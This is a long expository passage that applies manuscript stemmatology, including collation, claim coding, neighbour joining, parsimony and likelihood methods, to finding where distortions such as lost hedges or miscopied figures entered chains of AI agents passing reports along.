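Textual critics have long known that these assumptions often fail. In Roelli's handbook, Chiesa compares the strict method to the law of uniform motion in a straight line. Nothing in nature moves exactly like that, but the law helps explain how real things move. He adds that editors of classical texts now often use the method to identify a few families or discard a few copies, without attempting a complete stemma. An auditor could reasonably use the method in this limited way too.

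### How closely a change can be placed

Even when all three assumptions hold, the method places a change on a branch of the stemma, and a branch can stand for any number of hops. A simulation by Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, shows why. They generated complete family trees of imaginary medieval manuscripts, most of which were then lost, and reduced each tree to the stemma that a perfect critic could recover. They first deleted every lost manuscript with no surviving descendants. They then deleted every remaining lost manuscript with only one surviving line of descent, because comparing the survivors could never reveal it. The only lost manuscripts left in the stemma were those where at least two surviving lines split.

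The same limit applies to a chain of agents. Number the texts from 0, the source document, to n, the final output, so that hop k turns text k − 1 into text k. Suppose that texts i and j survive, that everything between them is gone, and that no surviving text branches off in between. Text i has the right reading and text j has the wrong one. For a single change that persists, the possible places are

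hop i + 1, hop i + 2, …, hop j,

which makes j − i candidates. Whichever of them is the true one, the surviving texts would be exactly the same, so no comparison of those texts can choose between the candidates.

If only the first and last texts of a 100-hop chain survive, comparing them shows that a change happened but not at which of the 100 hops. Knowledge from elsewhere, such as how quickly hedges usually disappear, may make some hops more likely than others, but it isn't evidence about this particular chain. Saving every tenth text would cut the candidates to ten. If a report that branched off from text 60 also survives and has the correct reading, the change must have happened after hop 60, provided nobody corrected that report.

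Editors of manuscripts nearly always face long gaps in the record. Camps and colleagues examined 117 stemmata of medieval French epics and romances, and only about 2% of the lines in them joined two surviving manuscripts. Printed books can leave a much more complete record. *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022) shows a genealogy of the editions of an Italian grammar first printed in 1516, as an example of a tree in which scholars may know every member. A complete set of saved agent outputs is more like the editions of the grammar than the manuscripts of the epics and romances.

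If every text is saved and the error persists once an agent has made it, an auditor can find the hop where it entered by repeatedly halving the interval, without reading all 100 outputs. Suppose the error entered at hop 37. Text 50 is wrong, so the error entered at one of the first 50 hops. Text 25 is right, which leaves hops 26 to 50. Text 37 is wrong and text 31 is right, which leaves hops 32 to 37. Texts 34 and 36 are both right, so the error entered at hop 37. This takes six checks. For n hops, the number needed is at most log₂ n, rounded up, which is seven for 100 hops, since 2⁷ = 128.

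Halving is less reliable if errors can be repaired and then reintroduced. It will still find a hop that received a correct text and produced a wrong one, but an earlier hop may have done the same before the error was repaired. When a reading can change back and forth like this, as the manager's doubt did in the simulated company, the auditor has to check every text.

### Finding the root

The example has relied on S to show which readings were innovations. Without S, the collation still shows how the five reports group together, but two of the changes become impossible to place. The rows for the sites and the audit condition both divide A, B and C from D and E, so both differences arose between X and Z, but either change could have gone in either direction. The original may have had "all three sites", which an agent on the way to Z corrected. Likewise, the original may have had no audit condition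 until an agent on the way to X added one. The unrooted tree has seven branches, and its shape allows the root to be on any of them.

S shares "two of three sites" with D and E, and "subject to audit" with A, B and C. The root must therefore lie between X and Z, with one change on each side.

Henri Quentin, a Benedictine who worked on the Latin Bible in the 1920s, treated linking the witnesses and finding the root as separate tasks. He compared manuscripts in threes. If manuscript Q sometimes agrees with P against R, and sometimes with R against P, but P and R never agree against Q, then Q lies between the other two. This gives the chain P–Q–R, but not its direction. Roelli's handbook shows six stemmata that fit such a chain. In one, P is the ancestor of Q, and Q of R; in another, the order is reversed; in a third, P and R were both copied from Q.

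To choose among such stemmata, a critic has to judge which reading came first, and some errors make that easy. Roelli gives an example from a medieval Latin dialogue by Petrus Alfonsi. The words "non est idem" ("is not the same") occur twice in one passage, and one family of manuscripts lacks everything from one occurrence to the other, evidently because of eye-skip. It's much harder to believe that somebody later added text that happened to fit so neatly between the repeated words. The family without the text therefore has the later reading, and the root lies outside that family.

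Biologists can often avoid such judgments by adding a distant relative to their data and seeing where it joins the tree. Roelli points out that this seldom works for texts, which usually have no distant relative because their authors wrote them from scratch.

When an auditor has no reliable source document, timestamps can still rule out some directions of copying, because no agent can work from a text that doesn't exist yet. If C was written an hour after A and B, it can't have been their exemplar, X. But timestamps don't show who copied whom, and the oldest surviving text isn't necessarily the closest to the root. Chiesa notes that a late copy of a lost early manuscript may be more valuable than an older manuscript at the end of a long line of copies. Similarly, the first report that anyone saved may already be the product of twenty hops. The auditor also needs to know when an agent wrote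 the text, which may differ from when the file was last saved.

### Why so many stemmata split in two

The best-known attack on the method came from Joseph Bédier, who reported in 1928 that 105 of the 110 stemmata he had examined split into exactly two branches at the top. He thought this was too many to be true.

When the original is lost and three independent branches survive, two will usually agree against the third and the editor can follow them, but with only two branches there is no majority. If S were lost, X and Z would agree on the 4.7%, so the archetype must have had it. But they would disagree about the sites and the audit, and the editor would have to choose. Bédier suspected that editors wanted the freedom to choose, perhaps without realising it, and so kept sorting manuscripts into groups until only two were left. He advised them to give up reconstruction, print one good manuscript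 and correct only its most glaring errors.

If Bédier was right, auditors should worry too, because the top of any stemma might partly reflect the preferences of whoever drew it. His observation that most stemmata have two branches has held up fairly well. Later counts of other collections, which Camps and colleagues list, put the share between 69% and 83%, compared with his 95%.

The main reply is that the loss of manuscripts produces two-branched trees even when editors make no mistakes. A small calculation shows how. Suppose that copyists made three copies of an original, and that each copy's line of descendants has a 30% chance of leaving at least one survivor, independently of the others. The chance that all three lines survive is

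0.3³ = 0.027,

and the chance that exactly two survive is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189.

So if the surviving tree still splits at the original, it has only two branches there 87.5% of the time (0.189 out of 0.216), even though the real tree had three. If each line had a 90% chance of surviving, this would happen only 25% of the time. When just one line survives, the first split lies further down, where the same kind of loss has also thinned the branches.

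Vincenzo Guidi and Paolo Trovato tested the idea on a real genealogy by removing between 10% and 90% of the printed editions of Sannazaro's *Arcadia*, an Italian work whose tree has three main branches. Trovato reports in Roelli's handbook that removing 10 to 30% changed little. When they removed 70% or more, the tree had at least a 60% chance of ending up with two branches, and both often came from a single branch of the full tree. Some critics objected that printed books don't spread as manuscripts do. Trovato answered that a model needn't copy every feature of what it represents. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the differences are unimportant here.

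Camps and colleagues simulated copying as well as loss. In each three-month step of their model, every manuscript has a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of perishing. After 250 years copying stops, and for another 250 years manuscripts can only perish. They simulated 10,000 traditions for each pair of rates and had an algorithm draw the correct stemma for each, so no editor's preferences could influence the trees. With the rates that best matched medieval French epics and romances, only about 1% of manuscripts survived, and 60 to 64% of the stemmata split in two at the top.

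Camps and colleagues' conclusion that they have solved Bédier's puzzle seems a little strong. Two-branched trees made up 77% of the real stemmata, with an interval of 65 to 86%, so the simulations fall just short. They also used this share to help choose the rates, so the partial match isn't an independent prediction. The real trees were also more lopsided than the simulated ones. Still, copying and loss can clearly produce a majority of two-branched trees without any bias, which is enough to refute Bédier's inference from the numbers alone. The remaining gap could come from something the model leaves out, such as fires that destroyed whole libraries, or from editors who did prefer two-branched trees.

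Lost reports matter to auditors too, even if they hold the source document and don't need a majority. If an orchestrator sent the same text to ten agents but the surviving reports all descend from two of them, the stemma will have two branches and no trace of the other eight. The number of branches is therefore a poor guide to how many agents received the text.

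## Turning paraphrased text into comparable readings

The table of five pilot reports had a row for the saving, another for the sites, and one clear reading per report in each. Real reports aren't laid out this way, so before looking for shared errors, an auditor has to decide what counts as a place in the text and which words of each report belong there. In manuscripts, the order of the words nearly settles this. When agents rewrite every sentence, the auditor has to choose a unit of comparison, and that choice determines which changes can be detected.

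### Collating word by word

Scribes copy word by word. Gelein (2021), in *Simulating Mistakes*, points out that written versions of a story therefore differ much less than oral ones, even though scribes misread letters, swap in synonyms and sometimes copy a marginal note into the text. Most words stay the same, and an editor can use them to line up the copies. Zammit (2024), in *Computational Stemmatology*, collated 28 manuscripts of *Phareta Fidei*, a medieval anti-Jewish tract in Latin, and found 639 places to compare. All 28 manuscripts had the same reading at 354 of them.

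Zammit used CollateX, a program that splits each text into words, matches identical words across the texts and inserts gaps so that the rest lines up. Each distinct reading at a place then gets a letter, and a gap gets a dash. If three manuscripts have "cut", "cut" and "reduce" at one place, they get A, A and B there. A whole manuscript becomes a string such as AABA-BAB, which a tree-building program can read. *Can the Language of the Collation Be Translated* (Hoenen, 2022) treats this alignment as the prerequisite for building trees automatically.

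Paraphrase removes the fixed words that alignment needs. Here is the claim about the pilot scheme, with three invented later versions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | The scheme may cut costs by 4.7% at two of three sites, subject to audit. |
| Miscopy | The scheme may cut costs by 47% at two of three sites, subject to audit. |
| Faithful paraphrase | Pending an audit, the pilot could reduce spending by 4.7% at two of three sites. |
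| Distorted paraphrase | Pending an audit, the pilot could reduce spending by 4.7% at all three sites. |

The miscopy lines up with the source word for word, so its one wrong word stands out. The faithful paraphrase lines up only in "the" and in "by 4.7% at two of three sites". "Pending an audit" looks like an addition at the start and "subject to audit" like an omission at the end, although they state the same condition. "Scheme", "may", "cut" and "costs" all look like substitutions. A word-by-word collation therefore records ten changed words in a sentence that makes the same claim. For the distorted paraphrase it records twelve, without showing which two change the claim.

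### Measuring how far apart two texts are

Some methods avoid alignment problems by reducing the whole comparison to one number. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text makes long and short texts comparable. Another method counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. It treats the two lists of counts, a and b, as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

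cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts use the same words the same number of times and 0 when they have no words in common. The source and the faithful paraphrase each have 15 words, with no repeats, and share nine, so their cosine similarity is 9/15 = 0.60.

| Compared with the source | Edit distance in words | Divided by the longer length | Cosine of word counts |
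|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopy | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 10 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Distorted paraphrase | 12 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

By both measures, the version that makes the saving ten times too large is by far the closest to the source. Word counts ignore order, so they don't change when the audit moves to the front of the sentence, but they are also identical for "Paris outsold Rome" and "Rome outsold Paris".

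A single distance cannot show which claim changed, because many different sets of changes produce the same score. Suppose that another agent had written "will" for "may", which loses a hedge, and a third had written "programme" for "scheme", which is harmless. Both versions would have an edit distance of 1 and a cosine of 0.93, the same as the version with the miscopied number.

A more recent approach compares *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine as well. This approach handles synonyms much better, but it can miss small changes in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similarity of 0.96 between a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" and a copy saying that it "may very well be available".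 Adding a negation to one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the weakness to the way embedding models learn words from their surroundings, which are nearly the same in "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". In all 180 of the simple comparisons in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), reversing a statement changed the embedding less than restating it did. But a reversal may take only one extra word, while a restatement replaces many. Once the comparison allowed for the size of the edit, reversals had the larger effect in 29 of 36 cases. So embeddings do register negation, but an auditor has trouble using them to detect it because the harmless rewording in an ordinary paraphrase is usually much larger than the harmful change.

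Training embedding models helps only partly. *Focus On Facts* (2026) presents one trained to respond to changed facts and not to style. Its test, like the choice between the faithful paraphrase and the miscopy, compared a faithful rewrite with a near copy that had altered facts. Training moved 98.5% of the comparisons in the right direction, but the model still ranked the faithful rewrite closer to the original in only 29.37% of pairs. The test was hard because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the near copies 116.

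Embedding similarity can remain reassuringly high after heavy losses, and it does not show which items were lost. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured a similarity of about 0.78 between the original library article and its version after 100 hops, although about two thirds of the marked items were gone.

### Family trees built from distances

A table of distances among many texts can show which are closely related, even though a single distance can't locate a changed claim. Marmerola, Oikawa and colleagues tested this on news articles in *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees* (2016). They used a program to generate family trees of 10 to 50 versions by swapping synonyms, inserting or correcting misspellings, and adding or removing adjectives, adverbs and whole sentences. They then measured the distances between versions and joined the versions into the tree with the smallest total distance.

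They tried edit distance, word frequencies and a compression distance. The last of these rests on the fact that two similar files take up little more space compressed together than one of them does alone. If C(x) is the compressed size of file x, and xy is the two files joined end to end, the distance is

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

The best method compared word frequencies, giving extra weight to words and short phrases that occurred in few of the texts. Even when the edits at each step amounted to half the length of the text, it recovered 94 to 98% of the links between a version and its direct copy, if the direction of copying is ignored. It picked the right root only 28 to 34% of the time, which matters less to an auditor who already has the source document.

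On the revision histories of Wikipedia articles, edit distance recovered about 88% of the links. Word frequencies recovered 78 to 81%, partly because they miss changes in word order.

Both tests were fairly easy for the method, because no version was missing and most edits left the surrounding sentence intact. A collection of short student answers came closer to real paraphrase. Some students had copied from a Wikipedia article, and others had revised it lightly or heavily. Marmerola and colleagues' method chose the article as the root in three of five groups and placed it next to the root in the other two. But it also put 38 answers by students who hadn't used the article into the trees. The method assumes that all the texts have a common ancestor, and even an unrelated text has a nearest neighbour. An auditor who collects reports from several teams would first have to establish that the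 reports have a common source.

Zammit extended the experiment to paraphrased text, using T5, an early language model. In trees of 20 versions, T5 rewrote between 10% and 50% of the sentences at each step. The reconstructions became more accurate as T5 rewrote more, though Zammit plots the accuracies without giving the numbers. Zammit explains that T5 often changed only one or a few words in a sentence, so versions with little paraphrasing were almost impossible to tell apart, and more rewriting gave the methods more differences to work with. The experiment therefore tests light rewording and can't show what happens when an agent recasts every sentence. Word frequencies again worked better than embeddings, which such small edits barely changed.

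The results on texts copied by hand were mixed. Zammit scored each tree by roughly how often it correctly showed which of two texts was closer to a third. On copies of an English translation of *Parzival*, a medieval German poem, the best method using aligned words scored 84.4%, the best using embeddings scored 77.9%, and word frequencies scored 71.6%. On a Finnish text with 30 of its 67 versions withheld, word frequencies scored 82.3% and aligned words at most 67.2%. The methods also built their trees differently, so the unit of comparison may not explain these gaps.

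*Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models* (Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo, 2025) used heavier rewriting but only a single hop. Six models, including Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4-mini, paraphrased 100 invented news items. To test whether the rewrites, taken together, approximated the original, the team took the median at each position across their embeddings and compared the result with the original's embedding. In another condition, half the models gave the news a positive slant and the other half a negative one.

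| Similarity to the original | Paraphrase | Slanted rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all versions | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| Llama 3 | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.895 | 0.981 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.845 | 0.870 |

Under plain paraphrase, the median was closer to the original than any single model's text. Under slanted rewriting, Phi-4-mini, the model that had drifted least, was as close to the original as the median. Aguilar-Canto and colleagues compare this result to Bédier's preference for a single good manuscript. They also say that a single model beat the median under paraphrase, but their figures don't support that.

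The second column is more troubling for an auditor. Five of the six models scored higher when instructed to slant the news than when they only paraphrased it, though Gemma 3's gain was negligible. The prompts differed between the conditions, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but a text can clearly have a similarity of 0.98 and still be biased.

Another limitation is that the experiment recovers a median embedding, which an auditor rarely needs. This is a list of numbers close to the original's embedding, and nobody can tell from it whether the saving was 4.7% or 47%. The experiment also had only one hop, so it could not test whether the method locates where distortion entered a chain.

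### Coding what each text claims

The remaining option is to compare claims. The auditor lists the points in the source document, such as a number, a name, a date, a hedge, a condition or the source of a statement, and records what each later text has for each point. Here are the four versions of the pilot sentence again.

| | Source | Miscopy | Faithful paraphrase | Distorted paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
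| Saving | 4.7% | 47% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Certainty | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Sites | two of three | two of three | two of three | all three |
| Condition | audit | audit | audit | audit |
| As letters | AAAA | BAAA | AAAA | AABA |

The faithful paraphrase now matches the source exactly, and each distorted version differs from the source only in the row where its claim changed. The last row has the same form as Zammit's strings of letters, so the tree-building programs can use it too.

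Ghafouri and Ferrara's list of items in the library article is a simple version of this, but they recorded only whether each item survived. An auditor also needs to know what appears in its place, such as "47%".

When a sentence is split into claims, making "subject to audit" a separate claim leaves it unclear what is subject to audit. If the whole sentence is one claim, the collation shows that something in it changed but not what. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) suggests a structure that avoids both problems. A claim has a core of subject, relation and object, plus any number of labelled qualifiers. The paper's example is the statement that, as of 2026, France has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. The core is the population of France, 64.5 million, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. The pilot sentence would have the scheme cutting costs by 4.7%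 as its core, with qualifiers for certainty, place and condition, and each of these can be a row in the collation. Qualifiers are common. In a set of long answers by GPT-4, the paper's system attached at least one to 39% of the claims it extracted.

An auditor codes the parts of a text separately to see which one changed. Breaking the text up doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. When Liu and colleagues had models verify short claims against supplied evidence, the models did slightly better with the whole claim than with its parts.

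Claim coding discards wording that can show how texts are related. The two paraphrases both begin "Pending an audit, the pilot could reduce spending by", which strongly suggests that one came from the other or that they share a recent ancestor. In the coded table, the faithful paraphrase looks no closer to the distorted one than the source does. A word-by-word collation works for these two sentences, and the only difference it shows is "two of" against "all". It makes sense to keep a record of claims to find what changed and a record of wording to help group the texts. Shared wording needs some caution, though, since two copies of the same model may well produce the same phrase independently.

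The auditor also has to decide in advance which differences count, such as whether "nearly 5%" is a new reading and whether "could" expresses the same degree of doubt as "may". Editors make similar decisions before they collate. The transcription of *Phareta Fidei* that Zammit used kept most variant spellings but expanded abbreviations and ignored the manuscripts' irregular punctuation. A number that an agent calculates from an earlier one, like the growth rate in the Boeing example, should have its own row with a note of what it depends on.

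### When the extractor makes the mistake

Coding hundreds of reports by hand is slow, so an auditor will probably have a language model do it. That model may also distort the text. If it records "could reduce spending" as a definite reduction, the collation will show a lost hedge, and the auditor will attribute the loss to an agent that kept the hedge.

Under good conditions such errors are fairly rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misstated its source and three other claims had been missed. Liu and colleagues' judges found that 1.5 to 2% of the claims extracted from the long GPT-4 answers didn't follow from the text. Splitting everything into core claims without qualifiers raised this to 7 to 9%.

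*NSF-SciFy* (2025), which extracts scientific claims from descriptions of research grants, reports an error rate of 2.6% in 802 claims from a small model. The kinds of error are more worrying than the rate because they include stating a hedged claim as fact and dropping a key qualifier, which are the distortions an auditor is looking for.

Even a low extraction error rate can mislead an auditor when the agents are accurate. Suppose an auditor codes 20 claims in each of six reports, for a total of 120 readings. At an error rate of 2.6%, about three readings will be wrong. If the agents also changed three claims, about half of the apparent innovations will be the extractor's errors.

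Missed claims can be far more common. In a sample of tweets about a US election, the model in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) produced a full or partial match for only 190 of the 338 claims that a human expert had written down. In a collation, each of the other 148 would look like an omission by an agent.

Splitting or merging facts during claim extraction can be harmless in fact-checking but cause problems in collation. Researchers inspected 50 sets of extracted claims for *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a tool for checking medical answers. In 12 sets the model had split one fact into several claims, and in eight it had merged several facts into one claim. For example, it turned a sentence with three facts about ibuprofen into a single claim. A fact-checker can still verify that claim, but a collator will find no matching claim in a text where the three facts were extracted separately.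 Extraction methods also produce very different numbers of claims. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), one method extracted 12,533 claims from a set of answers, and another extracted 29,036 from the same sentences.

A fixed list of questions avoids most of this. The auditor asks of every report, "What saving does it give?" and "At how many sites?", and allows "not stated" as an answer. The auditor still needs a second, open-ended pass to catch claims that an agent added. The extractor should see one report at a time and not the source document, since it might otherwise fill in the 4.7% it read there. Hiding the source doesn't remove this risk entirely, because the extractor can still add outside knowledge, which was one of the two most common causes of unsupported claims in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*.

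An auditor can detect some extraction errors from their pattern. A random error usually affects one text but not the next. In a strict chain, an agent that receives a text without the 4.7% can hardly restore it, so if the figure seems to vanish and then return, the extractor probably missed it once. Consistent errors are harder to spot. If the extractor always records "could reduce" as a firm prediction, every report with that phrase will appear to share an innovation, and the auditor may mistake it for a joining error.

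### Coding the reports twice

The usual way to measure such errors is to have two coders separately answer the same questions about the same reports. Neither should know which agent wrote a report or where it stood in the chain, because knowing might lead them to expect an error. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong or the question is unclear, and a person rereads the report to decide.

Simple agreement is a misleading measure here, because most readings haven't changed. Suppose that two coders each check 100 readings and mark 10 as changed, with six in common. They agree on 92 of the 100, the six they both marked and the 86 that neither did. But two coders who marked 10 each at random would agree about 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

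κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. This correction for chance made a large difference when Liu and colleagues had two models judge whether qualifiers distorted the meaning of a claim. On the long answers, one judge flagged 2.2% of the claims and the other 1.6%, so they must have agreed on at least 96%, but kappa was only 0.42. Most of the agreement was on claims that neither judge flagged, and they agreed much less often on which claims were distorted.

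Double coding can't reveal mistakes that both coders make, and two language models may well share a tendency such as reading "could" too strongly. At least one coder should be a person, if only for a sample, and someone should recheck some of the readings on which both coders agreed. Another easy check is to run the extractor several times on the source document. The auditor already knows what that document says, so any departure from it is the extractor's error.

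Some readings will stay doubtful, and coders shouldn't enter them in the collation as omissions. If the coders can't agree on what a report says about the audit, its entry should read "unknown", because "not stated" would record their uncertainty as a change made by an agent. Zammit draws a similar distinction for manuscripts between passages that a scribe skipped, which are evidence about copying, and passages lost to damage, which are only gaps in the data. Tree-building programs can leave such gaps out when they calculate distances.

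## Computing the family tree and testing its branches

An auditor can draw the tree for five reports by hand, but the number of possible trees grows very fast as reports are added. *Terminology and methods*, Manafzadeh and Staedler's chapter in Roelli's handbook, gives 15 possible trees for five witnesses, about two million for ten, and about 2.2 × 10²⁰ for twenty. These figures are for trees with no root and only two-way splits.

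For more than a handful of reports, the auditor needs a program. It takes the coded collation, searches for the tree that best fits the readings, and works out on which branch each reading changed. That last step locates a distortion. An auditor who already knows which agent wrote to which can skip the search and go straight to the last step.

### Joining the closest texts

*Neighbour joining* builds a tree from distances. For the five reports on the pilot scheme, the distance between two reports can be the number of claims on which they differ.

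| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

It might seem enough to keep joining the two closest reports. But a report that some agent rewrote heavily is far from all the others, including its nearest relative. Neighbour joining corrects for this by calculating, for every pair i and j among n texts,

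Q(i, j) = (n − 2) × d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

where d is the distance between the two and R is the sum in the last row of the table. The program joins the pair with the lowest Q. For D and E that is 3 × 0 − 8 − 8 = −16, against −14 for A and B and −10 for A and C. It replaces D and E with a single point, recalculates the distances and repeats. The result is the tree from the earlier example without its root: A with B, D with E, and C in between.

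The method is fast enough for hundreds of texts, but the distances don't preserve the claims themselves, so an auditor has to go back to the collation to find out what changed and where.

Missing text can also distort a tree built from distances. In *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology*, Merivuori and Roos examined a poor tree drawn by a program that compares compressed files. The program had put copies with long gaps next to one another, whether or not they were related. When Merivuori and Roos filled each gap with words taken at random from the same place in the other copies, the tree's score rose from 53% to 61%. Two very short summaries could likewise look related only because both agents left out most of the source document.

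### Counting changes

*Maximum parsimony* works from the readings themselves and selects the tree that explains them with the fewest changes. A reading found in only one witness doesn't help choose between trees, because it adds one change to every tree.

Programs often count the changes on a given tree with an algorithm by the biologist Walter Fitch, which *Ancestral Reconstruction* (Joy, Liang and colleagues, 2016) explains. Here is the algorithm applied to the audit condition in the five reports, on the original tree and on a rival that separates D from E.

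```
Original tree             Rival tree

S                         S
├── X                     ├── P
│   ├── Y                 │   ├── Y
│   │   ├── A  audit      │   │   ├── A  audit
│   │   └── B  audit      │   │   └── B  audit
│   └── C  audit          │   └── D  none
└── Z                     └── Q
    ├── D  none               ├── C  audit
    └── E  none               └── E  none
```

Suppose at first that nobody has S. The algorithm works upwards from the surviving reports. If the two texts below a lost one share a possible reading, the lost text gets that reading. If they share none, it gets the possible readings of both, and the algorithm counts one change.

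| Lost text | Original tree | Rival tree |
|---|---|---|
| Y | audit | audit |
| X or P | audit | audit or none (1 change) |
| Z or Q | none | audit or none (1 change) |
| S | audit or none (1 change) | audit or none |
| Total | 1 change | 2 changes |

The algorithm then works down the tree. Each lost text takes the reading of the text above it if that is one of its own possibilities. Otherwise, the reading must have changed on the branch between them. On both trees, the top text could have either reading, and a program without further information would have to pick one arbitrarily. Here the source document, S, has the condition, so the top text is assigned that reading.

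On the original tree, X then has the condition and Z doesn't, so the change is on the branch from S to Z. On the rival tree, P and Q both have the condition, and the changes are on the branches to D and E. The same five reports therefore point to one early agent on the original tree and two late agents on the rival tree.

Adding the rows for the saving and the sites gives three changes on the original tree and five on the rival, so the original tree is better. Finding the best readings for one tree is quick, but nobody has a fast way to find the best tree. Programs start from a reasonable tree, try small rearrangements and keep the improvements, so they may miss the best tree.

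Parsimony also assumes that changes are rare and all equally likely, which suits a careful copyist better than an agent that summarises. If two agents rewrite heavily, their texts may share readings by chance, and parsimony tends to group those texts together, a problem biologists call *long-branch attraction*.

Changes that always go in the same direction can also mislead parsimony. Joy and colleagues describe an experiment on a virus that infects bacteria, in which biologists bred several lines and so knew the true family tree. The clear patches that the virus makes in a layer of bacteria tended to shrink, and parsimony could not recover the ancestor's patch size without preserved samples from earlier generations. Agent chains similarly lose hedges more often than they add them. If every surviving report has lost a hedge, parsimony will put the loss before their common ancestor, and a saved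 intermediate text may be the only evidence that it happened later.

### Allowing for easy changes

Likelihood methods model how often each change happens instead of counting the changes. This matters most for the lost report Z, the weakest part of the five-report tree. The only evidence for Z is the missing audit condition.

Suppose that the condition has the same probability p of disappearing on any branch, and that no agent restores it. If Z existed, the condition either disappeared before Z or survived in Z and disappeared twice afterwards. The probability that D and E both lack it is

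p + (1 − p)p²

If D and E instead came separately from S, the probability is p². The probability of the surviving readings, given a tree and a model, is that tree's *likelihood*. A Bayesian method also starts with a *prior*, the probability of each tree before looking at the readings. Here are the results if both trees are equally probable beforehand.

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood if Z existed | 0.052 | 0.625 |
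| Likelihood if Z did not exist | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Probability that Z existed | 95% | 71% |
| Probability of a single loss, between S and Z | 91% | 57% |

A loss rate of 0.05 might suit a claim that agents usually keep, and 0.5 fits Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article, where hedges had a half-life of one hop. Parsimony gives a single loss between S and Z at both rates. That answer is fairly safe at the lower rate but only slightly more likely than not to be right at the higher one. The model can also use a higher p for a branch that covers more hops, whereas parsimony treats all branches alike.

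Real programs do this for all the claims at once and for many trees. The widely used program MrBayes samples one million trees by default, with more probable trees appearing more often. It estimates the probability of a branch as the share of sampled trees that contain it. Manafzadeh and Staedler warn that these probabilities are often close to 100% on real data and that an oversimplified model can inflate them.

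The standard models come from genetics. In the simplest, every change is as likely as its reverse, so a lost audit condition would be as likely to reappear as it was to vanish. That is clearly wrong in a strict chain. An auditor could estimate more realistic rates from a few fully logged runs of the same pipeline and apply them to the runs whose logs are gone.

### Methods made for texts

Two methods were designed with manuscripts in mind. Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki (2006), in *A Compression-Based Method for Stemmatic Analysis*, presented the one now called RHM, after their initials. Like parsimony, it looks for the tree with the least change, but it measures change by compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, the cost of producing y from x is

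C(x, y) − C(x)

or how much the compressed file grows when someone adds y to it. An exact copy costs nothing. The program cuts the texts into segments of about ten words and fills in each lost text with whichever surviving segments keep the total cost lowest. It then rearranges the tree at random, up to 2.5 million times per run, and sometimes accepts a worse tree so as not to get stuck.

The paper's small example uses five versions of a four-word Latin phrase about St Henry of Finland. The best tree needs five changes and shows which branch each one is on. Replacing "sanctus" with "beatus" takes five bytes, and each of the other changes takes three. The change from "ex" to "in" happens on two separate branches, so the method doesn't assume that identical readings always have one origin.

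Compression is a sensible way to measure the changes scribes make, since they often alter a few letters or swap two words. It works less well for changes to claims because, as with edit distance, a lost decimal point can register as a smaller change than a harmless synonym. RHM also needs texts that line up word by word, and paraphrases don't.

The other method, Semstem, which Roos and Yuan Zou proposed in 2011, estimates the lost texts from the current tree, uses those estimates to find a better tree, and repeats. The University of Helsinki's *Semstem* page explains that the program allows a text to have more than two copies and can place a surviving text inside the tree as the ancestor of others. Most tree programs can't do this because, as *Trees of Texts* points out, biologists usually assume that no living species descends from another. That assumption is often false for agents' outputs,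 since a folder of them may well contain both a report and the summary an agent made from it.

### Keeping the families that fit together

Christophe Jurczak's *Testing stemmata against the evidence* (November 2026) describes a method closer to what an editor does by hand. The witnesses that share a reading form a proposed *family*. To get a rooted tree, Jurczak counts only departures from a chosen reference text. An auditor could use the source document as that reference.

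Two such families can belong to the same tree if one contains the other or they share no members. If they overlap in any other way, they *cross*, and at most one can be right. Suppose an auditor codes more claims in the five reports and finds these shared departures from S.

| Family | Claims that support it | Families that cross it | Total support of those families |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | BC | 1 |
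| A, B, C | 2 | CD | 3 |
| D, E | 2 | CD | 3 |
| C, D | 3 | ABC, DE, BC | 5 |
| B, C | 1 | AB, CD | 6 |

C and D share three departures, more than the number supporting either ABC or DE. But a tree that includes CD can't include either of those families. The best set with CD is AB and CD, with a total support of 6, while AB, ABC and DE have a total of 7. The program therefore selects AB, ABC and DE, which is the original tree.

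In general, let w(f) be the support of family f, and let y(f) be 1 if the tree includes the family and 0 if it doesn't. The program finds the values of y that maximise

Σ w(f) × y(f), subject to y(f) + y(g) ≤ 1 for every pair f and g that cross.

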